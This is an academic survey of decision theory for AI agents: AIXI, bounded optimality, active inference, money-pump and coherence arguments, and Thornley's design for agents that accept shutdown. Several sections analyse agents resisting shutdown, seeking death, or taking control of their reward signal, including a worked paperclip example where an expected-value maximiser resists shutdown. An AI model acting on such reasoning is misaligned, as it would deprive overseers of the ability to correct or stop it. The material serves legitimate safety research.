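Another prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifespan. It comes from a machine that uses random bits to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Whatever the agent does, the probabilities of what it will receive are the same, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

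Leike and Hutter themselves call such machines unnatural. That seems fair for the scrambling machine, since all its programs are longer than the agent's lifespan in steps. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because running an ordinary program on it takes only about four extra bits in the example above, and a simple dogma also takes few bits to describe on an ordinary machine. One could require a short translation to and from some reference machine, but someone would then have to choose the reference machine.

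These results affect the Legg–Hutter score too. Whatever prior the score uses, an AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum if the score uses a suitable prior. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any rival policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action at the point where the two first differ, and 0 forever for the rival's.

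Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest learning a suitable prior from large amounts of real data. That is a sensible way to build something useful, but it means that AIXI is an upper limit only relative to a prior, so two people with different priors may disagree about which of two agents is further along the scale.

An agent can do better by exploring more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes explores for its own sake, and its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero whatever its prior. To explore this much, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that never models its environment. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, usually takes the action with the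 highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. They prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best, provided that its hypotheses include the true one about its own future rewards. Agents that never randomise, including AIXI, cannot guarantee a margin smaller than 1/4 in every environment.

Even this guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal once it follows the best policy available there.

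### Utility functions and missing probability

AIXI maximises reward, but its beliefs and planning would work with other goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the total reward with a utility function over whole histories. The agent then maximises expected utility using AIXI's beliefs, and the environment doesn't need to send rewards. One of their motives is safety, since an agent that maximises its reward signal might take control of that signal, and a designer may prefer to specify the goal directly.

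The utility function has to be continuous, which here means that events make less and less difference the later they happen. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that does not discount can always earn more from Lattimore and Hutter's growing payment by collecting it one step later.

A second difficulty comes from programs that stop producing output. A program may run normally for 50 steps and then compute forever without returning anything. AIXI can't remove such programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify them all. The probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, anyone defining a utility function over histories must decide what the missing 0.1 means in order to assign it a value.

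AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no more percepts can't act again. The paper proves that AIXI treats death exactly like moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Because the formula adds nothing for the steps after death, the agent doesn't need to represent death and its designer doesn't need to decide how bad it is.

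The range of rewards determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid any action that is certain to kill it, as long as another action offers some reward. If we subtract 1 from every reward, they run from −1 to 0, and death becomes the best outcome. An agent whose rewards are all negative takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. The constants in the lift example had a similar effect, but there the designer could see that switching off would end the penalties. Here the mathematics implicitly gives death a reward of zero. A designer can make this reward explicit by adding a death state, whose reward then shifts along with the others.

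Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would still be dangerous. It might do great damage while trying to destroy itself, and giving it a safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

They also prove that the longer an AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. After 20 steps, its belief in the risky one has fallen from 50 to about 11 per cent, because the probability of surviving that long there is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The agent would reach this conclusion even if the risky environment were the real one. The reasoning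 is sound, since most agents in the risky environment would be dead by then. But a survivor can't learn that its confidence is misplaced, because the only evidence against it would be the agent's own death.

The confidence does not extend to dangers the agent avoids. An agent that never steps off a cliff never sees evidence against the fall being fatal.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death, because a hypothesis may stop making predictions without predicting that the agent dies. On that view, the missing 0.1 represents ignorance. It could belong to any continuation of the history, and the agent has no probabilities for dividing it among the continuations. They study a cautious rule for this case, under which the agent assumes the worst continuation.

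Whether an ending means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If an ending means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still pays 1 per step because this world has no smaller reward, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. The agent therefore chooses the risky action only if it treats an ending as ignorance.

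When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation has a total reward of 0, so the two interpretations give the same values. The usual AIXI can therefore be seen either as an agent that tries to avoid death or as one that assumes the worst when its hypotheses stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the second view, partly because it makes the values easier to approximate. They admit that this view doesn't justify the pessimism, and one could instead scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

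### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI is separate from its environment, like someone who sees a video game's screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game's code. Nothing in the environment can alter AIXI's policy, whereas a real machine runs on hardware that can overheat, break or be reprogrammed. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so it can't consider the possibility that the world contains itself or another AIXI.

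An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations, treating both as one sequence produced by a single program. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. They consider a very simple environment that returns whichever number the agent has just chosen, 0 or 1, and show that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never converge to this rule.

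It is unclear how much this affects behaviour. No program can produce such a sequence, and in the proof an adversary chooses it, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce it. Missing probability is again part of the cause. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 at each step lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment, but it is an open question whether it also learns environments with an element of chance.

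Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle themselves, and randomises where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used one to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own set of hypotheses, so it can model other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still has unlimited computation, and they find it unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

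*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines such an oracle with an agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. Because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, the agent expects others to resemble it and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

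This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so an agent defects if it treats the copy's move as independent of its own. An agent that gives a 0.9 probability to the copy making the same choice values cooperation at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defection at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

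Meulemans and colleagues regard this as rational for an agent that belongs to the world it reasons about. Causal decision theorists disagree, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Both agents maximise expected reward with the same payoffs but disagree about which probabilities to use, and neither model of what an agent pursues specifies which ones are correct.

### Satisficing

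All these agents have unlimited time to think before acting. The economist Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He suggested that they "satisfice", meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it.

Suppose someone is selling a car. Offers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, finding each buyer costs 2, and a refused buyer does not come back. A seller with an aspiration level of 80 accepts the first offer of at least 80. This takes five offers on average, which cost 10 to find, and the accepted offer averages 90, which leaves 80. A level of 90 takes ten offers on average and leaves 95 − 20 = 75, while a level of 60 leaves 80 − 5 = 75. The best level is 80, and a seller who uses it behaves exactly like someone who maximises expected profit after search costs, without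 ever comparing all the offers.

Most satisficers will not have calculated their aspiration level, though, and a level of 60 can describe someone's behaviour well. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian accept satisficing as a description of people and organisations but find it too narrow as a guide for designers, because it adjusts the aspiration level but not the rest of the agent's design.

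### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian start from a problem with the idea of a perfectly rational agent. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the best move, even when its clock is about to run out. No program can do this, because working out the best move takes time. A program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

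The program could be designed to choose its calculations as carefully as its moves. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. But deciding which calculations are worth doing also takes calculation, and is often harder than choosing a move.

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to optimise the program instead of the action. Let M be a particular machine, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that program l achieves when it runs on M in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

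l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. A machine can always meet the definition, because the best program is by construction one that it can run.

Russell and Subramanian apply it to a machine that sorts mail. The machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures:

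| Procedure | Running time | Expected quality of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and when it does, the machine uses the best answer it has. If it runs the procedures in order, it has the quick answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the medium one from 7 to 10, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slow procedure gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running only the medium one also gives 0.25, and no other order does better.

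The best program depends on both the machine and the environment. If we double the machine's speed, running only the slow procedure gives 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, which is now the best possible. If a letter always arrived after exactly 10 seconds, the slow procedure would be best even on the original machine. The sorter doesn't compare utilities itself, because whoever designed the program has already compared them.

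Limited computation can change what kind of behaviour agents show, as well as how well they perform. When two players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. If each player is instead a machine with limited memory, almost complete cooperation can be an equilibrium. Abraham Neyman proposed this theorem in 1985, and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved it in 1994.

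One objection is that bounded optimality only moves the impossible calculation from the agent to the designer, who must search an enormous set of programs. Russell and Subramanian solve simple cases such as the mail sorter exactly. For harder cases, they define a weaker property that ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when comparing algorithms. Bounded optimality also assumes that the designer knows the range of environments the agent will face. A program that is best on average for that range may do badly outside it, like a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest when the ball of dung is missing.

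Russell and Subramanian suspect, without proof, that cutting down an ideal reasoner is a poor way to design a good bounded program. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about starting from the ideal. Training a language model to predict text rewards it for compressing the text, so they regard the training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, to which engineers can add planning. They call this a conjecture, and list long tasks, robust planning and continual learning among the weaknesses of present models.

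### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes one design for an agent with limited computation. In Levine's presentation, the agent keeps a simplified belief about the hidden state of the world. Exact updating would require a sum over every possible state, so the agent instead picks the best-fitting belief from a restricted family, which it can do without calculating that sum.

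Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to those it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so unwelcome observations are surprising. The agent prefers policies with a low value of

F(π) = Σ E[ −log g(xₜ) ] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), with both sums over the steps t,

where xₜ is the observation at step t, zₜ is the hidden state and I(zₜ; xₜ) is the information that the agent expects the observation to give about the state. In Levine's example, an animal that almost exclusively expects to be at 37°C is surprised when it gets cold, so it dresses more warmly.

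The first part of the formula is expected utility in another notation. If we set u = Σ log g(xₜ), minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected u. Any bounded utility function on single observations can be written this way, up to a constant. But such a goal is a sum over steps and depends only on what the agent observes, so it can't directly include what the vacuum cleaner's designer also wants, which is for the square out of sight to be clean.

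The second part has no counterpart in expected utility. AIXI gathers information only when it expects to use it, as in the example with ten steps left, whereas an active inference agent values information directly. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can stay put and observe something comfortable, which has a probability of 0.4 under its goal, or look and see where the food is, with a goal probability of 0.3 for each sight. With logarithms to base 2, staying put has a surprise of 1.32 and provides no information. Looking has a surprise of 1.74 but provides one bit of information, which lowers its score to 0.74. The agent therefore looks, while an expected utility maximiser with the same goal and no further steps would stay put.

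Critics once objected that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. That would follow if surprise meant departure from the agent's own predictions. Levine gives the standard reply that the goal distribution can make darkness surprising and the information term gives the agent a reason to look around. The reply works, but the goal distribution then serves as a utility function, and we still need to explain where it comes from.

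Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes little computation. It works badly on the agent's last step, when the agent gives up comfort to learn something it will never use. Earlier in life, the same habit may lead the agent to food that it lacked the computing power to plan for. AIXI would make the right choice in both cases by working through every future in which the information might help.

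## Whether avoiding sure losses requires expected utility maximisation

An agent with limited computation may well violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. According to an influential argument in AI safety, violations expose an agent to sure losses, capable agents avoid sure losses, and so capable agents will act as if they maximised expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, developed it in essays in 2015 and 2019. Omohundro held that an agent whose preferences fit no expected utility function must have vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent pays one cent to turn a switch on, then another to turn it off again.

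The conclusion is a prediction about machines that do not yet exist, and reaching it seems to require almost no knowledge of how engineers will build them. Writers on AI risk have often added that such machines would gather resources and resist shutdown.

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales divided the argument into three premises. The first, "exploitability", is that someone could lead an agent that violates any one of the four axioms into a sure loss through a series of trades. The second, "avoidance", is that highly capable AI will not be open to such trades. The third, "informativeness", is that one can better predict what an AI will do by knowing that it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects all three as they stand, but thinks that a weaker argument can be built from what remains. Informativeness fails because some utility function fits any behaviour, so one cannot predict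 what the AI will do without also assuming what sort of utility function it is likely to have. Whether exploitability and avoidance hold depends on the details of the trades.

### A money pump in cents

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple, strongly enough to pay one cent for each swap. It starts with an apple and 100 cents. A trader gives it chocolate for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the chocolate and a cent, then the apple for the banana and a cent. The agent now has its apple back but only 97 cents, and after 33 such rounds it has the apple and one cent.

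Circular preferences can have ordinary causes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from 1955 about an academic choosing between three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the pay differs by $500, but the higher pay when it differs by $1,000. A corrupt dean can then charge $20 for each change of contract until the academic is back at the first one.

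An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this pump. In a single round of the fruit trades, the agent can see that if it traded the chocolate for the banana, it would then pay to get the apple back. It would end up with the apple and three cents less than it started with, and it likes the chocolate better. So it buys the chocolate for one cent and stops, with something it prefers to what it had.

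Gustafsson rearranges the offers to exploit an agent with foresight. The trader first offers to go away for one cent. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a banana for the apple, and if it refuses again, chocolate for the apple. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent uses backward induction, reasoning from the last offer to the first. At the last offer, it would take the chocolate. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between the banana and the chocolate, and would take the banana. At the first, it is choosing between the banana and the apple minus a cent, so it pays the cent. By refusing all three offers, it could have kept both the apple and the cent.

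### Options the agent cannot rank

An agent that can't compare two options violates completeness. Unlike a tie, this gap may remain when one option is made slightly better. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), gives the example of someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

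The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but cannot rank the album against either. It may swap the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer the album. It then has the egg it started with and is a dollar poorer.

But the agent's preferences did not require it to make these trades. It could have refused the second one, and the trader would then only have exchanged an album for an egg. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series of offers in which the agent pays because it is cautious. The agent starts with the egg, and the series ends as soon as it accepts an offer.

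| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 |
| 3 | The album |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 |

At offer 4, the agent might keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar, because it can't rank them. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with something worse than the album and couldn't leave it with anything better, so it would take the album. At offer 2, it might choose either the album or the egg minus $2. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave it with anything better than it would get by accepting. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, although it would have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

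This reasoning assumes that the agent's choice at each point depends only on what it can still get. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability, and it is the main point of disagreement about incomplete preferences.

### Independence and foresight

The money pump for independence uses a common pair of preferences. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each, so under independence the preference should not reverse.

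Suppose a die roll and a coin toss determine whether an agent with these preferences wins the one-third chance of $3 million. If the die shows 5 or 6, the agent gets nothing. If the die shows 1 to 4, the coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing. Before the roll, a trader offers to leave if the agent pays $10. If the agent refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, the trader will offer it $1 million in place of the coin toss.

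The agent knows that it would accept the million. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with a two-thirds chance of $1 million, which it likes less than its original gamble minus $10, so it pays. However the die and the coin fall, it is $10 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

This argument depends on how the agent treats its own later choices. Under backward induction, it predicts its later choice and assumes that it will then care only about the options still open. It could instead decide beforehand to refuse both offers and keep to that decision when the die shows 4. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Buchak's agent, which judges the whole spread of possible results, would want to choose this way.

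Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent acts against its own preferences. After a 4, it would rather have the million, because the one-third chance of getting nothing anyway, which had made the gamble look attractive, is gone. If the agent changes its preferences to match its plan, it in effect admits that the original ones were faulty. This is a serious objection to resolute choice as a rule for rational choice, but a weak one to the prediction that a machine might choose resolutely, because an engineer can build a program that carries out its plans whatever it would prefer along the way.

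The money pump also works only against an agent that strictly reverses its preference. To rule out an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between their mixtures with C, Gustafsson must also assume that making one possible prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. Neither argument applies to an agent that cannot compare the mixtures, so completeness is needed to rule that agent out.

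### Why continuity has no money pump

An agent violates continuity if it prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for a second bar. Suppose it also prefers two bars minus a cent to one bar. Since it prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, it will pay a cent to replace such a gamble with two bars for certain, whether the risk of death is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.0001 per cent.

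This agent keeps paying however small the risk becomes, whereas an agent that satisfied continuity would eventually stop. It does not suffer a sure loss, because each cent buys a real reduction in risk. Gustafsson finds its behaviour fanatical and calls the argument almost a money pump. He also cites a proof that one rule satisfying the other three axioms never leads to a sure loss. That rule compares lotteries first by their chances of the worst outcomes.

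Bales thinks this is enough to reject exploitability. He doubts that capable machines would need to avoid such payments. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of it even slightly. A swindler who promised infinite benefits for £100 would still have trouble getting the money, because the AI would check whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

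Bales suggests that one could drop continuity and use Hausner's lists of utilities, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds, at least when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

### What the cited theorems prove

Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others have supported the argument with a family of "coherence theorems". Such a theorem would prove that an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found none that proves this.

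The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms. None of them is about losses, and none gives a reason to expect that an agent will satisfy the axioms. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief, not preferences.

Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they too constrain only beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. It then spends 120 cents and receives 100 whether or not it rains. To avoid this loss, its probabilities should add up to 1, but an agent can follow that rule and still be unable to compare an egg with an album.

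The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding sure losses requires expected utility maximisation. It establishes that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid domination. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his own derivation.

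The argument needs a proof of its first premise, and money pumps do not provide one, because each relies on assumptions about how the agent plans. Some readers objected that theorems about coherence obviously exist, but their objection is only about a name.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms of transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness. This is true, but some of the money pumps work without completeness. The one with the apple, banana and chocolate needs only a circle of strict preferences, and the one with the die needs only a strict reversal. So an agent with incomplete preferences still has reason to avoid both patterns.

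### A policy that protects incomplete preferences

Under a rule Thornley proposes, such an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album then refuses the egg minus a dollar, because it gave up the egg itself. In the four-offer series, an agent that has refused the album at offer 3 will not take the album minus a dollar at offer 4, and one that has refused to pay $1 at the start will not pay $2 at offer 2. The agent can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay at offer 1, and it ends with either the egg or the album at no cost.

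The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred B to C but had to refuse B for being worse than A. But C would then be worse than A too, so turning down A could only have led to something worse, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

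This makes incomplete preferences easier to defend than circular ones. A resolute agent with circular preferences has to refuse chocolate that it wants more than its apple, whereas an agent following Thornley's rule uses its past choices only to decide between options that its preferences don't rank.

Gustafsson rejects a rule of this kind, arguing that once the agent holds the album, the original egg is no longer on offer and is a sunk cost. Since the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, it doesn't seem irrational to take the egg minus a dollar. Thornley answers that the argument about AI, unlike the argument about rationality, has to assume that capable machines will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. A machine that can protect itself by remembering those options has an obvious reason to do so.

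Remembering the options it has turned down restricts what the agent will choose later. Suppose it turned down the egg plus $100 to keep the album. It will then never exchange the album for the egg plus $50, even though it cannot rank the two. An identical agent that had not received the first offer might accept the second. After many refusals, the agent behaves much as if it had ranked everything. If it loses its record, the original money pump works again. Completing one's preferences also has drawbacks, because ranking every pair of options takes thought, and an agent that fills the gaps carelessly may make its preferences circular.

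### Avoiding losses and taking gains

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Thornley points out that an agent that trades only for something strictly better can miss free money. Suppose it has an egg and considers neither the egg nor an album strictly better. If it is offered the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, it refuses the first trade and misses the dollar it could have gained by making both.

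In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth withdrew the defence. He now argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit to more complete ones, or rewrite itself to have them, and so do strictly better by its original preferences.

For example, suppose an agent acts for two owners, Ann and Bob, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is better for both. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Ann 3 points and takes 1 from Bob, and the other gives Bob 3 and takes 1 from Ann. The agent can't rank either offer against refusing, and if it always refuses, neither owner gains anything. If it commits in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each owner gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average. It then acts as if it ranked outcomes by the owners' total, which is a complete ranking.

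The agent can make this gain without changing its preferences, though. Before it knows which offer will come, it prefers the plan of accepting to the plan of refusing, because the first is better for both owners. When the offer arrives, it has no preference against carrying out that plan. An observer who saw only these trades might attribute a complete ranking to the agent, but other pairs of outcomes could remain unranked. Wentworth's point still limits what an agent with incomplete preferences can do without missing such gains. It has to choose among whole plans, and many of its choices will look like a utility maximiser's.

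*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes two standards. One speaker expects well-optimised systems to take every certain gain. The other expects real systems only to avoid money pumps, which is a weaker and more common property. Omohundro's argument was about losses, so anyone who argues for completeness from missed gains needs the stronger standard and a separate reason to expect machines to meet it.

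### Whether capable machines would avoid every pump

The argument that AI systems will avoid sure losses is that developers, competition and the systems themselves will all push towards greater competence, and that losing money for nothing is incompetent. Bales accepts that there is some pressure of this kind but doubts that it would remove every vulnerability to such losses.

Company boards, for example, face strong competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have consistent preferences, yet the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Companies survive this, presumably because few outsiders can repeatedly sell a board the same three plans. There is some evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do. Bales suggests that a more intelligent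 agent notices more differences between situations, which gives its preferences more chances to conflict.

Exploitable preferences also do an agent no harm until someone exploits them. The exploiter has to know those preferences, have the right goods to trade and want to cheat the agent. In practice, people take advantage of one another through lies, threats and better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these.

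Satisfying the axioms takes effort and computation that could go into other abilities. It may also conflict with what the agent already wants. Suppose an AI with the preferences for fruit and chocolate designs a successor, and removes the circle by making the successor prefer apples to chocolate. The successor will then pay to exchange chocolate for apples, even though the first AI prefers chocolate to apples.

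Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to sure losses probably outweigh the benefits. He keeps a weaker claim, that AI will avoid sure losses enough to come closer to expected utility maximisation than it otherwise would, especially in situations that arise often or attract exploiters. Yudkowsky made a similar claim in 2015, that sufficiently optimised agents would appear coherent to people. An AI could have no money pump that humans could find and still violate the axioms elsewhere. The weaker claim therefore does not support conclusions about every choice an AI might make, and whether it will resist shutdown may be one of the exceptions.

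### Incomplete preferences in agents that accept shutdown

Thornley has used incomplete preferences to design agents that accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a difficulty that Thornley had earlier proved for agents with complete preferences. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

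Thornley (2025) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. The agent can prefer making four paperclips to making three if both lives end at the same step, but it has no preference between lives that end at different steps, however much either is improved. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses between the two at random.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. In his view, a realistic agent never chooses between a certain short life and a certain long one. Every length of life keeps some probability whatever the agent does, and its actions only shift the probabilities. He adds the condition that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally well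 would not bribe the owner to favour one of them.

Suppose that resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip at the first step but makes a longer life much more likely:

| Action | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | Probability 0.9, 1 paperclip | Probability 0.1, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | Probability 0.1, no paperclips | Probability 0.9, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

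An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of none if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if its life is long, so it allows shutdown. Under a further condition, it acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot change the probability of shutdown at any step. The design therefore gives up completeness only between lives of different lengths and otherwise keeps most of the standard model.

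To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues lower its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it does best by choosing a length at random. They reported in 2025 that the method works on simple reinforcement learning agents. One objection is that the agent would fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid money pumps. Thornley replies that it can avoid them by sticking to a plan instead, whether or not philosophers consider that rational.

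The guarantee does not cover every case. The agent might accidentally build a factory on top of the shutdown button, or create other agents that resist shutdown. It might also treat its own survival as evidence of how powerful it is. If it would therefore expect 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving to the second step, resisting is worse for a short life but better for a long one, so comparing the options at each lifetime length no longer determines whether it resists. Thornley expects such cases to be rare or easy to notice, but experiments on simple agents cannot yet confirm this.

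Benavoli and colleagues defend incomplete preferences for a different purpose, learning what people want. Developers often train a language model by making people choose between two of its answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes complete preferences will mistake this inconsistency for irrationality. This matters for control because, in their model, a machine always defers to a fully rational person but defers to an error-prone one only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable.

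For shutdown itself, however, they drop continuity instead of completeness. A shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over the machine's task, as in Hausner's lists. If the machine were unsure whether an instruction had arrived, it would keep checking as long as another check could lower the chance of disobedience even slightly, so it might never get to its task.

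## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Bales's objection that some utility function fits any behaviour predates his paper. Its best-known version in AI safety is in Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), where "coherence" means having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, yet maximises expected utility perfectly.

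### A robot with eight histories

Suppose a robot can twitch left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps, and observes nothing except its own twitches. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. We choose its policy by tossing a coin once, in advance, for every sequence of twitches it might have made so far:

| Twitches so far | None | L | R | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next twitch | L | R | R | L | R | L | L |

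The robot therefore produces LRR. If we give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, no policy can score more than 1. The robot scores 1 for certain, so it maximises expected utility.

Shah instead scores each step 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, much like Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reward for a single desired policy.

| History | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
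|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the whole history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, scored step by step | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

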